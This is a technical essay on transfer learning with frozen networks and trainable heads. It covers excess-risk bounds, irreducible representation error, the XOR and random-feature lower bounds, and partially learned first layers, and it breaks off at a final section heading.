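# Tuning only the final layers of a frozen network: representation quality and transfer bounds

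## Frozen representations, trainable heads and what transfer is meant to save

Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task, usually one with plenty of data, for another task where data are scarce. A neural network computes its output in layers, each working on the output of the one before. In the simplest form of transfer, an engineer takes a network already trained on, say, a million labelled photographs, freezes its early layers so they no longer change, and trains only the last layer or the last few on the new task, which may have only a few hundred medical scans. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, count this method among the most striking successes of the idea that different tasks share a common structure.

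A few hundred examples are too few to determine the millions of weights (adjustable numbers) in a network, but they may well be enough to determine the few thousand in its last layer. Training only that layer can therefore work with less data, but the engineer has to accept whatever the frozen early layers compute. Statistical learning theory can quantify both the benefit and the limitation, at least in simple cases.

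### A network in two parts

We can write the network as f(φ(x)), where the input x is a list of d numbers. The early layers compute the representation φ, which turns x into k numbers called features. The head f turns the features into a prediction. If the head is a single linear layer, the prediction is w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_kφ_k(x), and training the head means choosing the k weights w. The engineer chooses where to split the network, so the head can also be a small network of several layers.

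Much of the theory starts from the case where φ is linear too, with φ(x) = Bᵀx for a d × k matrix B. The whole network is then a linear function of x with d weights, and freezing B confines the weight vector to the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of B.

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual two-stage procedure for learning a representation φ from T source tasks, with n_S samples each, and reusing it on a target task. The first stage fits a single φ together with T separate linear heads, minimising the average training error over all n_S·T samples. The second stage discards those heads, keeps φ, and fits a new head on the n_T samples of the target task. Each source task might be to decide whether a photograph shows one particular kind of object. A single classification problem with many classes can replace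 the separate tasks, as Du and colleagues note, and this is closer to how engineers pretrain image networks in practice.

### What to train on the new task

Given φ, the simplest approach to the target task is a linear probe, which freezes every early layer and trains one linear layer on the features. This takes little compute because each example needs to pass through the frozen network only once, and the rest is ordinary regression. The survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes linear probing as a standard diagnostic of how good a representation is before any adaptation, and adds that good probe results on tidy benchmarks may hide weaknesses that appear in messier clinical data.

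Retraining the last several layers moves the cut towards the input, which makes the head more flexible but gives it more weights to estimate. Full fine-tuning trains all layers on the target task, starting from the pretrained weights. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the target data. There are many options between a probe and full fine-tuning. The benchmark in *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026), for instance, includes schedules that unfreeze the layers one after another, and LoRA, which trains only a small low-rank correction to each layer's weights.

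### Excess risk and the count of weights

To compare these options one needs a common yardstick. A predictor's risk is its expected loss on a fresh example from the task; the loss here is squared error unless stated otherwise. Some of that risk is unavoidable. If each observed value is a true function of x plus noise of variance σ², even a perfect predictor has risk σ². Excess risk is what remains after subtracting the risk of the best possible predictor, so with σ² = 1 an expected squared error of 1.3 means an excess risk of 0.3. (Du and colleagues put a factor of ½ in their loss, which halves all their figures. Tripuraneni and colleagues use the name "transfer learning risk" for the excess risk on the new task.)

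The excess risk of a trained head on a frozen representation has two sources. Representation error is the part that would remain even with the best head of the allowed kind. Estimation error is the extra risk from fitting the head on only n_T target samples. Freezing the representation is meant to reduce only the estimation error, and linear regression shows by how much.

Suppose y = θ·x + noise, where θ is a vector of d unknown weights and the noise is independent across samples with variance σ². Least squares estimates θ by minimising the squared error on n samples. *Learning Theory from First Principles* (Bach, 2025) gives a short proof that the excess risk, averaged over the noise and measured at the same n inputs, is exactly σ²d/n if the inputs determine the weights, which requires n ≥ d. The predictions that a linear function can make at those inputs form a d-dimensional subspace, and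 least squares projects the vector of n observed values onto it. The true signal already lies in the subspace, so the projection does not change it. The projected noise has an average squared length of σ²d, and dividing by n gives σ²d/n. Each weight therefore adds σ²/n to the excess risk, whether or not it matters for the prediction.

If k features are given and the target is a linear function of them, the same argument shows that the estimation error falls from σ²d/n_T to σ²k/n_T. With d = 1000, k = 10, σ² = 1 and n_T = 500, these formulas give 1000/500 = 2 without the features and 10/500 = 0.02 with them.

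The 2 is a nominal figure that understates the excess risk of regression on the raw inputs. With 500 samples and 1000 unknown weights, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that for n < d the worst-case excess risk is infinite for every method, unless something limits the size of the weights. The 0.02 is accurate, because the exact excess risk of least squares on k features, for fresh Gaussian inputs, is σ²k/(n_T − k − 1), here 10/489, or just over 0.02. By the same formula with d = 1000, raw regression would need about 50,000 target samples to match the ten features with 500.

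In a thousand dimensions, ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, is a more realistic choice than plain least squares. Bach derives a bound for it, σ‖θ‖√(tr Σ̂)/√n, in which d does not appear. Here ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector and tr Σ̂ is the total variance of the inputs (the sum of their mean squares). But if each of the 1000 inputs has unit variance, the total is 1000, and for a weight vector of length one the bound is about 1.4, which is higher than the excess risk of about 1 from always predicting zero. So ridge regression makes the baseline competitive only when the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, and in that case a learned representation can save less.

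The thousand dimensions still increase the amount of data needed. In the linear case, Du and colleagues bound the excess risk on the target task, up to constants and a logarithm, by σ²(kd/(n_S·T) + k/n_T), provided that the source tasks are varied enough. The term with d in it comes from learning B, and it shrinks as the amount of source data grows.

### Complexity: how well a class of functions fits noise

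Counting weights is enough to estimate how many samples a class of linear functions needs before its training error reliably estimates its error on new data, but networks need a more general measure. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proved risk bounds using the two measures in its title, which are now standard.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each of n inputs gets a label of +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, regardless of its content. For each set of labels, we take the highest average product of label and function value that any function in the class achieves. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over the coin tosses. It is zero for a class with a single function, since that function cannot adapt to the labels, and one for a class that can produce every pattern of ±1 on the n inputs.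 Gaussian complexity replaces the coin tosses with draws from a normal distribution. The two differ by at most a constant factor in one direction and a slowly growing logarithmic factor in the other.

If a class of functions can match meaningless labels, a low training error is weak evidence that the fitted function captures a real pattern. Bach proves that the largest amount by which the true risk exceeds the training error, over all functions in the class, is on average at most twice the Rademacher complexity of their losses.

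In the running example, the projection argument above gives a complexity of about √(k/n) for linear combinations of k features, restricted to those with mean square at most one on the n samples. With 500 samples, ten features give 0.14. A thousand raw inputs give 1, because their linear combinations can reproduce any labels on those samples.

For most classes with a fixed number of parameters, Gaussian complexity shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the intrinsic size of the class. Tripuraneni and colleagues use this to describe the saving from transfer for networks in general, with heads from a class F and representations from a class Φ. Once source data have supplied an accurate representation φ, the number of target samples needed scales with C(F). Learning the target task in isolation requires a number that scales with C(F∘Φ), the size of the class of whole composed networks, which can be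 far larger. Their bound on the target part of the error is √(C(F)/n_T), or about 0.14 in the example. It has a square root because it covers very general losses and heads. For squared loss, with a target that the features fit exactly, the faster rate k/n_T holds, which gives about 0.02 in the example.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

All the bounds on learned heads so far are upper bounds, which limit a particular method's excess risk on every task in some family. A small upper bound guarantees low excess risk across the family, but a large one doesn't show that frozen representations fail, because the method may do much better than the bound.

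A minimax lower bound shows that every method has at least a certain excess risk on some task in a family. Each method is measured by its excess risk on the task where it does worst, and the bound is a lower limit on the smallest of these worst-case risks. Every other method's worst-case risk is at least as large, so the bound holds for all methods.

Linear regression is a rare case where the upper and lower bounds match. Mourtada shows that when the true relationship is linear, least squares is exactly minimax for every non-degenerate input distribution, and the minimax excess risk is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1). With d = 1000, n = 2000 and σ² = 1, this lower bound is 0.999, and the minimax excess risk for Gaussian inputs is 1.001. The simpler estimate d/n gives 0.5, about half the correct value.

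Bach presents the proof for fixed inputs, and the same idea works for many other lower bounds. A method's worst-case error over all θ is at least as large as its average error over θ drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Ridge regression, with a penalty matched to the spread of that distribution, minimizes the average error, and its error has a closed formula. As the spread grows without limit, knowing the distribution helps less and less, and this error rises to σ²d/n. No method can therefore have a worst-case error below σ²d/n.

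A lower bound concerns the worst task in the family, and an engineer's task may be much easier. For example, ridge regression often beats least squares for particular weights, although not in the worst case. A lower bound also applies only to the methods it covers, so one proved for every head on a frozen φ does not apply to fine-tuning, which changes φ.

### When the features do not fit

The hundredfold saving assumed that the target is exactly a linear function of the k features, which a pretrained network does not guarantee. *Now We Know?* (2026) tests two pretrained models for satellite images, first with their early layers frozen and then with those layers fine-tuned. In one flood-mapping configuration, the frozen network scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned one, 0.894 against 0.889. On sea-ice mapping, a linear head on one model's frozen features scored 0.092 on a measure of overlap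 with the true map, where 1 is perfect, while the fine-tuned network scored 0.627. A larger head on the same frozen features reached 0.423, so the features contained some of the information the task needed, but in a form that a linear layer could not use.

Results on medical images are similar. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) tested linear probes at five depths of a pretrained network for classifying kidneys as normal or abnormal. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.605, compared with 0.840 for full fine-tuning. AUC is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes received each feature only as an average over the scan, so a better head might have narrowed the gap.

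A small estimation error did not help in cases like these. The bound σ²k/n_T covers only the error from fitting the head, and it is the same for ten wrong features as for ten right ones. When the k features are wrong, whether transfer still saves target samples depends on how much error the features leave, whether a few target samples can reveal or repair it, and when adapting φ itself is worth the extra samples.

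## What makes a representation poor: the error no final layer can remove

With unlimited target data, the estimation error vanishes and leaves only the representation error, which depends on the features and on which heads the engineer allows.

### A floor that target data cannot lower

Let F be the set of allowed heads, R(f∘φ) the risk of a head f on the representation φ, and R* the risk of the best possible predictor from the raw input x. The representation error is

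min over f in F of R(f∘φ) − R*.

The number of target samples does not appear in this formula. A head fitted to 50 samples and one fitted to 50 million both belong to F, so neither can have a lower excess risk than the minimum over F. More data can bring the trained head closer to this minimum but cannot lower it. The minimum is never negative, because f(φ(x)) is itself a function of x, and R* is the lowest risk that any function of x can reach. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) notes that the minimum is also nonnegative when φ corrupts the input with random noise.

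Adding heads to F can lower the floor but never raise it. The floor is lowest when F contains every function of the features, the case Sevetlidis (2026) studies in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*. A floor that holds for every head also holds for linear probes, since linear heads are among those functions. A more flexible head may remove a floor found for linear probes.

### The floor for squared loss

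Under squared loss the best predictor from x is E[y|x], the average of y at that input. A head receives only φ(x), so it has to give the same answer for all inputs with the same features. The best such answer is the average of y over those inputs, E[y|φ(x)]. For any head f, the error splits into three parts:

y − f(φ(x)) = (y − E[y|x]) + (E[y|x] − E[y|φ(x)]) + (E[y|φ(x)] − f(φ(x))).

If we square this and average, the cross terms vanish. The noise y − E[y|x] averages to zero at every input. The middle part averages to zero over each group of inputs with the same features, and the last part is constant over such a group. This leaves

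R(f∘φ) = σ² + mean of (E[y|x] − E[y|φ(x)])² + mean of (E[y|φ(x)] − f(φ(x)))².

The middle term does not depend on f, so no choice of head can reduce it. It measures how much E[y|x] varies among inputs that φ maps to the same representation. If φ does this to two equally common inputs at which y averages 1 and 3, the best head predicts 2 for both, and the middle term is 1.

The last term depends on the head and can reach zero if F contains the function E[y|φ(x)]. Otherwise, its minimum over F is the extra error from restricting the heads. Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, draws the same distinction for computations in general, using a data pipeline as the example. An early step may destroy a difference in the data, or the difference may survive but be unavailable to the later analysis.

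### Linear heads on linear features

Now let y = θ·x + noise and φ(x) = Bᵀx, with inputs of mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. A linear head w predicts (Bw)·x, so its excess risk is (θ − Bw)ᵀΣ(θ − Bw). As w varies, Bw ranges over the subspace spanned by the columns of B. The best w matches as much of θ as the subspace allows and leaves an excess risk of

θᵀΣθ − θᵀΣB(BᵀΣB)⁻¹BᵀΣθ.

When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the error floor is the squared length of the part of θ perpendicular to the subspace. In the running example, with d = 1000, k = 10 and σ² = 1, if θ has length one and the subspace contains 80% of its squared length, the floor is 0.2. That is ten times the estimation error of 0.02 that the ten features gave with 500 samples. Least squares on all thousand raw inputs has no such floor, and for Gaussian inputs its excess risk falls below 0.2 at about 6,000 samples.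 With more samples than that, it has lower excess risk than a head on the frozen features, however many target samples the head receives.

A missing direction may add little error, depending on the covariance of the inputs. If φ omits an input with weight 1 and variance 0.01, and the other inputs are uncorrelated with it, the omission adds only 0.01 to the excess risk. An input can also partly replace another that it is correlated with. Suppose y = x₂ and φ(x) = x₁, where both inputs have unit variance and their correlation is 0.9. The target's weight vector is perpendicular to the learned subspace, but the head 0.9x₁ has an excess risk of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. In a target population without this correlation, the minimum excess risk would be 1.

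For Gaussian inputs, no nonlinear head does better than the best linear one. The part of θ·x that the best linear head misses is uncorrelated with the features. For jointly Gaussian variables, this makes it independent of them, so no function of the features can predict it. For other input distributions, a nonlinear head may achieve a lower error.

Much of the theory assumes that the error floor can be zero. Du and colleagues assume that one true representation fits the source tasks and the target task exactly. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (Tinati and Tu, 2026) similarly assumes that some setting of the early layers makes the target an exact linear function of the features. As pretraining data grow relative to target data, the excess risk in that analysis approaches that of ordinary regression on the right features. These assumptions are not guaranteed to hold when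 an engineer reuses a network on an unrelated task.

A similar split holds for any fixed set of examples. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) shows that a linear head's squared error is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the part of the labels outside the span of the features, which no linear head can fit, and the second comes from the current head falling short of the best linear head. The split is exact for those examples, but the first part can badly understate the error that no linear head can remove on new data. With k linearly independent features and no more than k examples, a linear head can fit any labels, so the first part is zero even for useless features.

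### One task and three poor representations

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x₁x₂. There is no noise, so R* = 0. A predictor that always outputs 0 has a risk of 1.

Suppose first that φ(x) = x₁. Whichever value x₁ takes, x₂ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so E[y|x₁] = 0 and no head can have an error below 1. Even a head with a billion weights and unlimited training data does no better than always predicting 0, because φ discards the information about y.

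If φ(x) = (x₁, x₂), the representation keeps all the information in the input, but a linear head can't extract what it needs to predict y. The head ax₁ + bx₂ + c has risk 1 + a² + b² + c², because y has mean zero and is uncorrelated with both inputs. This is smallest when a = b = c = 0, so the best head again predicts the constant 0. Logistic regression likewise assigns a probability of one half to all four inputs. A linear rule that outputs only a class can get three of the four right, so the failure is less complete when measured by accuracy.

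This is the classic XOR problem, since y is −1 exactly when the two inputs differ. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, explains why a two-layer network can solve it: the first layer can move the two inputs that differ to a single point. Here a head with two hidden units is enough, because

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

equals y in all four cases. This head uses only the sum x₁ + x₂, so it would also be exact on a representation consisting of that one number. Both x₁ and x₁ + x₂ are single features, but only the sum determines y.

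A similar product appears in a trained network. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the features of a GPT model that had learned from records of Othello games, as described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The probes reached 99% accuracy at predicting whether a stone belonged to the player about to move, but only 62–75% at predicting whether it was black or white. If we code each variable as ±1, a stone's colour is the product of its ownership and the colour of the player about to move. A linear head may therefore be unable to read colour from features that let it read ownership.

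*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looked for inaccessible information in language models, across 72 combinations of model and task. The model's own output layer recovered the answer from intermediate features in 61 cases, and a rescaled version of that layer recovered it in one more. Five cases needed a two-layer probe, and no method worked in the remaining five. In one of the cases that needed the two-layer probe, the output layer ranked the right answer among its top ten only 8% of the time, against 91% for the probe. But neither of the simpler methods was a linear probe trained from scratch, which might have recovered the answer in some of the cases that needed two layers. A flexible probe can also learn an answer that the features do not make easy to read. For the colours of objects, the two-layer probe did at least as well on a control task as on the real one.

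For the third representation, let φ contain 0.01·x₁x₂ and a hundred irrelevant features of unit variance. A linear head with a weight of 100 on the first feature fits the target exactly, so the representation error over all linear heads is zero. But the useful feature is so small that ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01 times the squared weights chooses a weight of about 1 instead of 100, even with unlimited data, and its risk is 0.98. To recover the feature, the penalty has to be far below 0.0001, the variance of the feature, and a penalty that small barely restrains the weights on the hundred irrelevant features.

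Plain least squares is unaffected by feature scale, but it needs at least as many samples as features to identify the useful one. With 50 samples and 101 features, many heads fit the training data perfectly, and the one with the smallest weights relies mostly on the large irrelevant features. The useful feature's small scale also slows gradient descent. A step size that is stable for features of unit variance reduces the error along the small feature by about one part in 10,000 per step.

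Rescaling every feature to unit variance removes this problem if the small feature is accurate. If φ adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to that feature, the best linear head has a risk of one half, and no head can bring the risk to zero. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) analyses the general trade-off by limiting the size of the head's weights to K. Raising K lets the head fit better, but it also makes the class of heads more complex and multiplies the effect of errors in φ by up to K. With a weight of 100, an error of 0.005 in the small feature changes the prediction by 0.5.

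Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a milder case of weak scaling in a small network that he trained to compute the logical AND of every pair of 100 inputs. A linear head on the hidden units can also produce the XOR of a pair, but in his worked example it needs weights of up to 13.3 on the combined output of a group of units, compared with at most 4 to recover one of the inputs. If the second input never varies in the training data, the XOR cannot be distinguished from the first input, and a penalty on the weights will usually favour the first input. Newgas notes that this preference may reverse for some networks and penalties.

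Poor linear probe performance does not by itself show which of these faults is present. Sevetlidis (2026) points out in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* that a probe may fail because the information is absent, the probe is too simple, there are too few samples, or training went wrong.

### What retraining several last layers can cure

Retraining the last three layers instead of the last one makes the head a small network and ends φ earlier. This can make inaccessible information usable. In the example, a linear head on (x₁, x₂) has a risk of 1, and adding one hidden layer reduces it to 0. The sea-ice results in *Now We Know?* fit this pattern, since a larger head did much better than a linear one on the same frozen features. An extra layer can also amplify a feature with a small scale, but only with large weights or long training.

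Retraining the final layers cannot recover information that the frozen layers have lost. If the frozen layers output only x₁, no layers placed on top can reconstruct x₂. But if they output (x₁, x₂) and the old last layer dropped x₂, replacing that layer solves the problem. Because each layer is a function of the one before it, freezing fewer layers can never raise the lowest error achievable when the head can be any function.

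Even a linear head can work better when the network is cut at an earlier layer. Lee and colleagues report several studies of language models in which linear probes worked best on middle layers, including one that found layer 15 of 28 best for properties such as truthfulness and refusal. They note that nobody can fully explain this yet, because existing theory predicts linear structure at the last layer.

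### The same features under another task or another loss

A representation is good or bad only for a particular task. The representation x₁, for example, is perfect for predicting x₁ and useless for predicting x₁x₂. Lee and colleagues build this into their definition of a linearly represented feature, which specifies the model, the layer, the quantity to predict, the distribution of inputs, a loss and a tolerance. The feature is linearly represented if some linear head has an expected loss within the tolerance. The same network can pass for one relation and fail for another. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, linear maps captured relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but failed for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive.

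The error floor also depends on the loss, even for the same data. Suppose two equally common kinds of patient have a 55% and a 95% chance of a disease. A classifier scored on accuracy should predict "disease" for both, so merging the two kinds in the features doesn't reduce its accuracy. Under squared loss, the best head on the merged features predicts 75% for both, and the formula above gives a floor of 0.2² = 0.04. Sevetlidis shows that, in general, a representation suffices for accuracy if it determines the most likely class, for squared loss if it determines E[y|x], and for log loss if it determines the probability of every class.

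The log loss of a forecast is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the class that occurred. The best head on φ forecasts the class probabilities given φ(x). Any head's expected loss therefore exceeds that of the best forecast from x by at least the uncertainty about y given φ(x) minus the uncertainty given x. This difference is the conditional mutual information I(y; x | φ(x)), the information about y that x contains and φ(x) does not. For the two kinds of patient, it is 0.119 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

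Sevetlidis first tested this formula on a simulated task whose input consists of a sign S and a level T from 1 to 5. The probability that y = 1 ranges from 0.55 to 0.95 when S is positive and from 0.45 down to 0.05 when it is negative. S therefore determines which class is more likely, and T affects only how likely it is. A representation that kept only S matched the full input's accuracy of 0.750 but had a log loss of 0.562 instead of 0.504. The gap of 0.0584 agrees with the predicted 0.0585. Squared error on the 0/1 labels rose from 0.1676 to 0.1875, which matches the predicted minimum increase of exactly 0.02.

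In the next experiment, a network learned the representation. T now had ten levels, and the probabilities ranged from 0.52 to 0.98 on the positive side and from 0.48 to 0.02 on the negative side. Sevetlidis trained an encoder with two hidden layers of 64 units to compress the input to a single number. He used a classification loss and added noise to that number during training. He then froze the encoder and trained a new head, also with two hidden layers, to minimise log loss on 12,000 fresh samples. The table gives averages over 30 runs, each tested on 50,000 samples.

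| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.750 | 0.499 |
| Network trained on the full input with log loss | 0.749 | 0.499 |
| Frozen encoder, new head | 0.749 | 0.516 |
| Same encoder after full fine-tuning | 0.749 | 0.500 |
| Best forecast from S alone | 0.750 | 0.562 |

The frozen encoder is about as accurate as the others, but its log loss is 0.017 higher than that of the network trained on the full input. Fine-tuning removes almost all of this gap, so the task was learnable from the same inputs.

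Sevetlidis attributes the penalty to information that the encoder discarded, but the penalty may not apply to every head. The input takes only twenty distinct values, and an encoder with a continuous output will almost certainly map them to twenty different numbers, from which a sufficiently flexible head could recover T exactly. The trained head was also not the best possible one. The best head on any representation is perfectly calibrated, whereas the frozen model's average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 0.033, against 0.012 and 0.013 for the other two networks. More likely, compression placed the levels of T so close together that an ordinary head could not fully separate them, which would make this a case of weak scaling.

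Two less controlled image experiments support the same conclusion. On simple drawn shapes, frozen encoders trained for classification gave a log loss of 0.536, against 0.524 for encoders of the same size trained with log loss, at almost the same accuracy. On photographs labelled by many people, an encoder trained on the majority label predicted the distribution of labels with a loss of 0.936, against 0.769 for an encoder trained on the full distribution. But the second encoder was also better at predicting the majority label (0.765 against 0.701), so the change of training loss may not explain the whole difference.

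### The objection that a wide network loses nothing

Modern networks often have layers wider than their input, and these layers usually map different inputs to different features. One could then argue that φ(x) determines x, so no information is lost and the representation error is zero.

If F contains every possible head, a representation is poor only if it loses information about the label. As *Conditional probing* (2021) observes, any two representations that determine each other are then equally useful. A pretrained network that loses nothing would be no better than the raw pixels or an invertible scrambling of them. A sufficiently wide layer with random weights typically preserves the input too, so preserving information cannot explain why pretraining is useful.

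Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set of permitted predictors. Under their definition, computation can create usable information, although it cannot create information in the ordinary sense. In the running example, a linear head can extract nothing about y from (x₁, x₂) but everything about y from the product x₁x₂, even though the product contains less information about the input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reported the same pattern in image networks. Linear classifiers did better on the features of deeper layers, although no layer can contain more information than the layer before it.

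For a wide network, the relevant floor is the lowest error that the heads an engineer can train are able to reach. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, estimated this floor for linear probes on 169 image encoders pretrained without labels. Up to about 2019, the largest source of error was that the features did not make the classes linearly separable, even though the architectures were capable of it. In later encoders, fitting the probe on limited data contributed more. A lower floor did not guarantee better accuracy with few labels. One encoder reached 76% against another's 74% when the probe had the full training set, but 37% against 63% when it had three images per class.

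## Random features, the extreme case of a frozen network

An untrained representation is the easiest frozen representation to analyse. A two-layer network computes k features φᵢ(x) = s(vᵢ·x + bᵢ), where s is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, s(t) = max(0, t), and combines them with head weights w₁, …, w_k. In a random-feature model, the vectors vᵢ and biases bᵢ are drawn at random and then fixed, so training changes only the head. Computer scientists introduced the method as a substitute for kernel methods that needs less computation. Kernel methods fit nonlinear functions by comparing each new input with the training inputs. The error floor of a random-feature model depends only on the target, the inputs, the number of features and the distribution from which the features are drawn, so theorists can often calculate it.

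### Training the head is a convex problem

The prediction is linear in the head weights, so the squared loss is a convex quadratic function of them. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and with a suitable step size it approaches the lowest training loss that any head can reach.

Training the first layer as well removes the guarantee that the loss is convex. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their head weights, gives a different set of weights with the same loss, but averaging the two sets usually gives a higher loss. This could not happen if the loss were convex.

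### Why enough random features can fit any continuous function

Suppose that a function f equals an average over random neurons, f(x) = E[g(v)·s(v·x)], where g gives a coefficient to each possible v. If we draw k neurons and set wᵢ = g(vᵢ)/k, the network's output is the average over a sample, which approaches f as k grows. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, bound the largest error over all inputs of length at most one. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

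(LC/√k)·(4 + √(2 ln(1/δ))),

where C is the largest absolute value of g and L limits the slope of s. Halving this bound takes four times as many features.

They also construct a suitable g for every polynomial, provided the power series of s contains the powers that the polynomial needs, as the exponential function's does. By the Weierstrass approximation theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the unit ball arbitrarily well, so random-feature models with enough neurons can too.

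The number of neurons may be enormous. For a polynomial of degree q, the limit on C contains the factor (12d)^(2q²), which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for a quadratic in ten inputs, and the number of neurons grows with the square of that limit. This upper bound is very loose. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) cites a much better result, that slightly more than d^q random neurons, and as many samples, are enough to learn a polynomial approximation of degree q. For d = 1000, that still means at least a million neurons for a quadratic and a billion for a cubic.

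### Random directions in a linear problem

The linear case shows why many random features are needed. Let s(t) = t, without biases, and let y = θ·x, where θ has length one and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. The head can produce any weight vector in the span of v₁, …, v_k, which is a random k-dimensional subspace, so the error floor is again the squared length of the part of θ perpendicular to that subspace.

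A random k-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction k/d of θ's squared length, so the floor averages 1 − k/d. With d = 1000, the floor averages 0.99 for ten random features but is zero for any ten features whose span contains θ. Yehudai and Shamir prove that for k ≤ d/2 the floor is at least 1/4, except with probability exponentially small in d. With random features, the floor reaches zero only at k = d, when the head has as many weights as regression on the raw inputs and so saves no samples.

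### A single ReLU neuron

For a nonlinear target, the number of features can have to grow exponentially with d. The main theorem of Yehudai and Shamir takes standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and a noiseless target that is a single ReLU neuron, y = max(0, θ·x + b). Let any random procedure choose k features without reference to the target, from functions whose root-mean-square size is at most exp(c₂d). Then, for d above some constant, there is a neuron with ‖θ‖ = d³ and |b| ≤ 6d⁴ + 1 for which the following holds with probability at least 1 − k·exp(−c₃d). Every head with a mean squared error of at most 1/50 satisfies

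k · max|wᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d) / (200d⁴).

Here c₂ and c₃ are positive constants that do not depend on d. Either the number of features or the size of the head weights must therefore grow exponentially with d. The features can be entire deep networks with random weights. A stronger version holds if every feature begins with a random linear map of the input whose rows are uniform on the unit sphere. In that case, there is a b for which every θ of length d³ is hard to fit.

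The proof uses a zigzag wave ψ that rises and falls between −1 and 1. If θ has length d, θ·x has a standard deviation of d, so ψ(θ·x) passes through many periods as x varies. For any fixed function h, the squared correlation between h(x) and ψ(θ·x), averaged over all directions of θ, is at most 20·E[h²]·exp(−cd). This average is small because a high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Waves along these directions are nearly uncorrelated, so a single function can correlate strongly with only a tiny fraction of them.

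For any k features chosen in advance, some wave is therefore nearly uncorrelated with all of them. A head can raise the correlation to at most k·max|wᵢ| times an exponentially small number. Unless k·max|wᵢ| is exponentially large, the squared error is close to the mean square of the wave, which is at least 1/6. The wave is a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons (and a constant) that share the same θ and differ in their biases. Features that fit every one of these neurons accurately would also fit the wave, so at least one neuron must be hard to fit. Multiplying that neuron by d² gives the length d³ in the theorem.

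A mean squared error of 1/50 is a demanding standard. A neuron with ‖θ‖ = d³ and no bias has an output with a standard deviation of about 0.58d³, or 580,000 for d = 100, while the theorem concerns heads with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.14. If we rescale the neuron so that θ has length one, that limit becomes about 1/(7d³).

A rough fit needs far fewer random features. A quadratic polynomial captures about 97% of the variance of a ReLU neuron without bias, so by the result that Dandi and colleagues cite, slightly more than d² random features are enough to capture that much. The theorem therefore rules out a precise fit with a feasible number of random features, but a rough fit may still be possible.

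Gradient descent on the neuron itself has to find only d + 1 parameters. Earlier work cited by Yehudai and Shamir proved that gradient-based methods learn a single neuron efficiently from Gaussian inputs. Most of those proofs omit the bias, but Yehudai and Shamir do not consider this a real obstacle. Training can turn the neuron's weight vector towards θ, whereas random features have to cover all directions in advance.

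Making every layer trainable does not guarantee this advantage. Several proofs that gradient descent succeeds on very wide networks depend on the first-layer weights hardly moving from their random starting values. A network trained this way is in effect a random-feature model, so the same lower bound applies to it.

### A first layer that has learned part of the target

Some frozen layers are only partly adapted to the task. Dandi and colleagues studied this case with Gaussian inputs and targets that depend on only a few of the d input directions. They take one or more large gradient steps on the first layer, each with a fresh batch, then freeze that layer and fit the head by ridge regression. A single step with a batch size proportional to d can align the neurons with at most one direction of the target. Learning several directions in one step requires a batch size that grows at least as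 fast as d².

Suppose that the first layer has learned only the directions in a subspace U, and that the number of neurons stays fixed as d and the number of samples grow. Dandi and colleagues prove that every head with bounded weights then has a mean squared error of at least

E[Var(y | x_U)],

up to a term that vanishes as d grows, where x_U is the projection of the input onto U. This is the floor for squared loss with x_U in place of φ(x). For example, let y = x₁ + x₁x₂ and suppose that the first layer has learned only x₁. Given x₁, the remaining variance of y is x₁², which averages 1. The total variance of y is 2, so half of it is out of reach even with unlimited target data.

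Wider networks can partly overcome this limit. Even after a gradient step, each neuron keeps a random component in the directions it has not learned, and with many neurons these components act as random features. Dandi and colleagues prove that if neurons and samples both grow in proportion to d, the head can also fit functions that are linear in the unlearned directions, with coefficients that may depend on the learned ones. In the example, x₁x₂ is linear in x₂ once x₁ is given, so a wide network can learn it after one step. But if y = x₁ + x₂x₃ and the first layer has learned x₁, the network still cannot learn x₂x₃. In simulations with d = 256, one gradient step greatly reduced the error for the first target but gave no improvement over random features for the second.

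They conjecture that if neurons and samples grow like d^κ, the head can learn at most polynomials of degree κ in the unlearned directions. Training the first layer for longer may be much more efficient. In the first example, a second step with a batch proportional to d is enough to learn the direction x₂, while random features need about d² neurons and samples. The second target cannot be learned in any fixed number of such steps, because x₂x₃ is not linear in any new direction once x₁ is given.

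### Approximate representation is enough for learning

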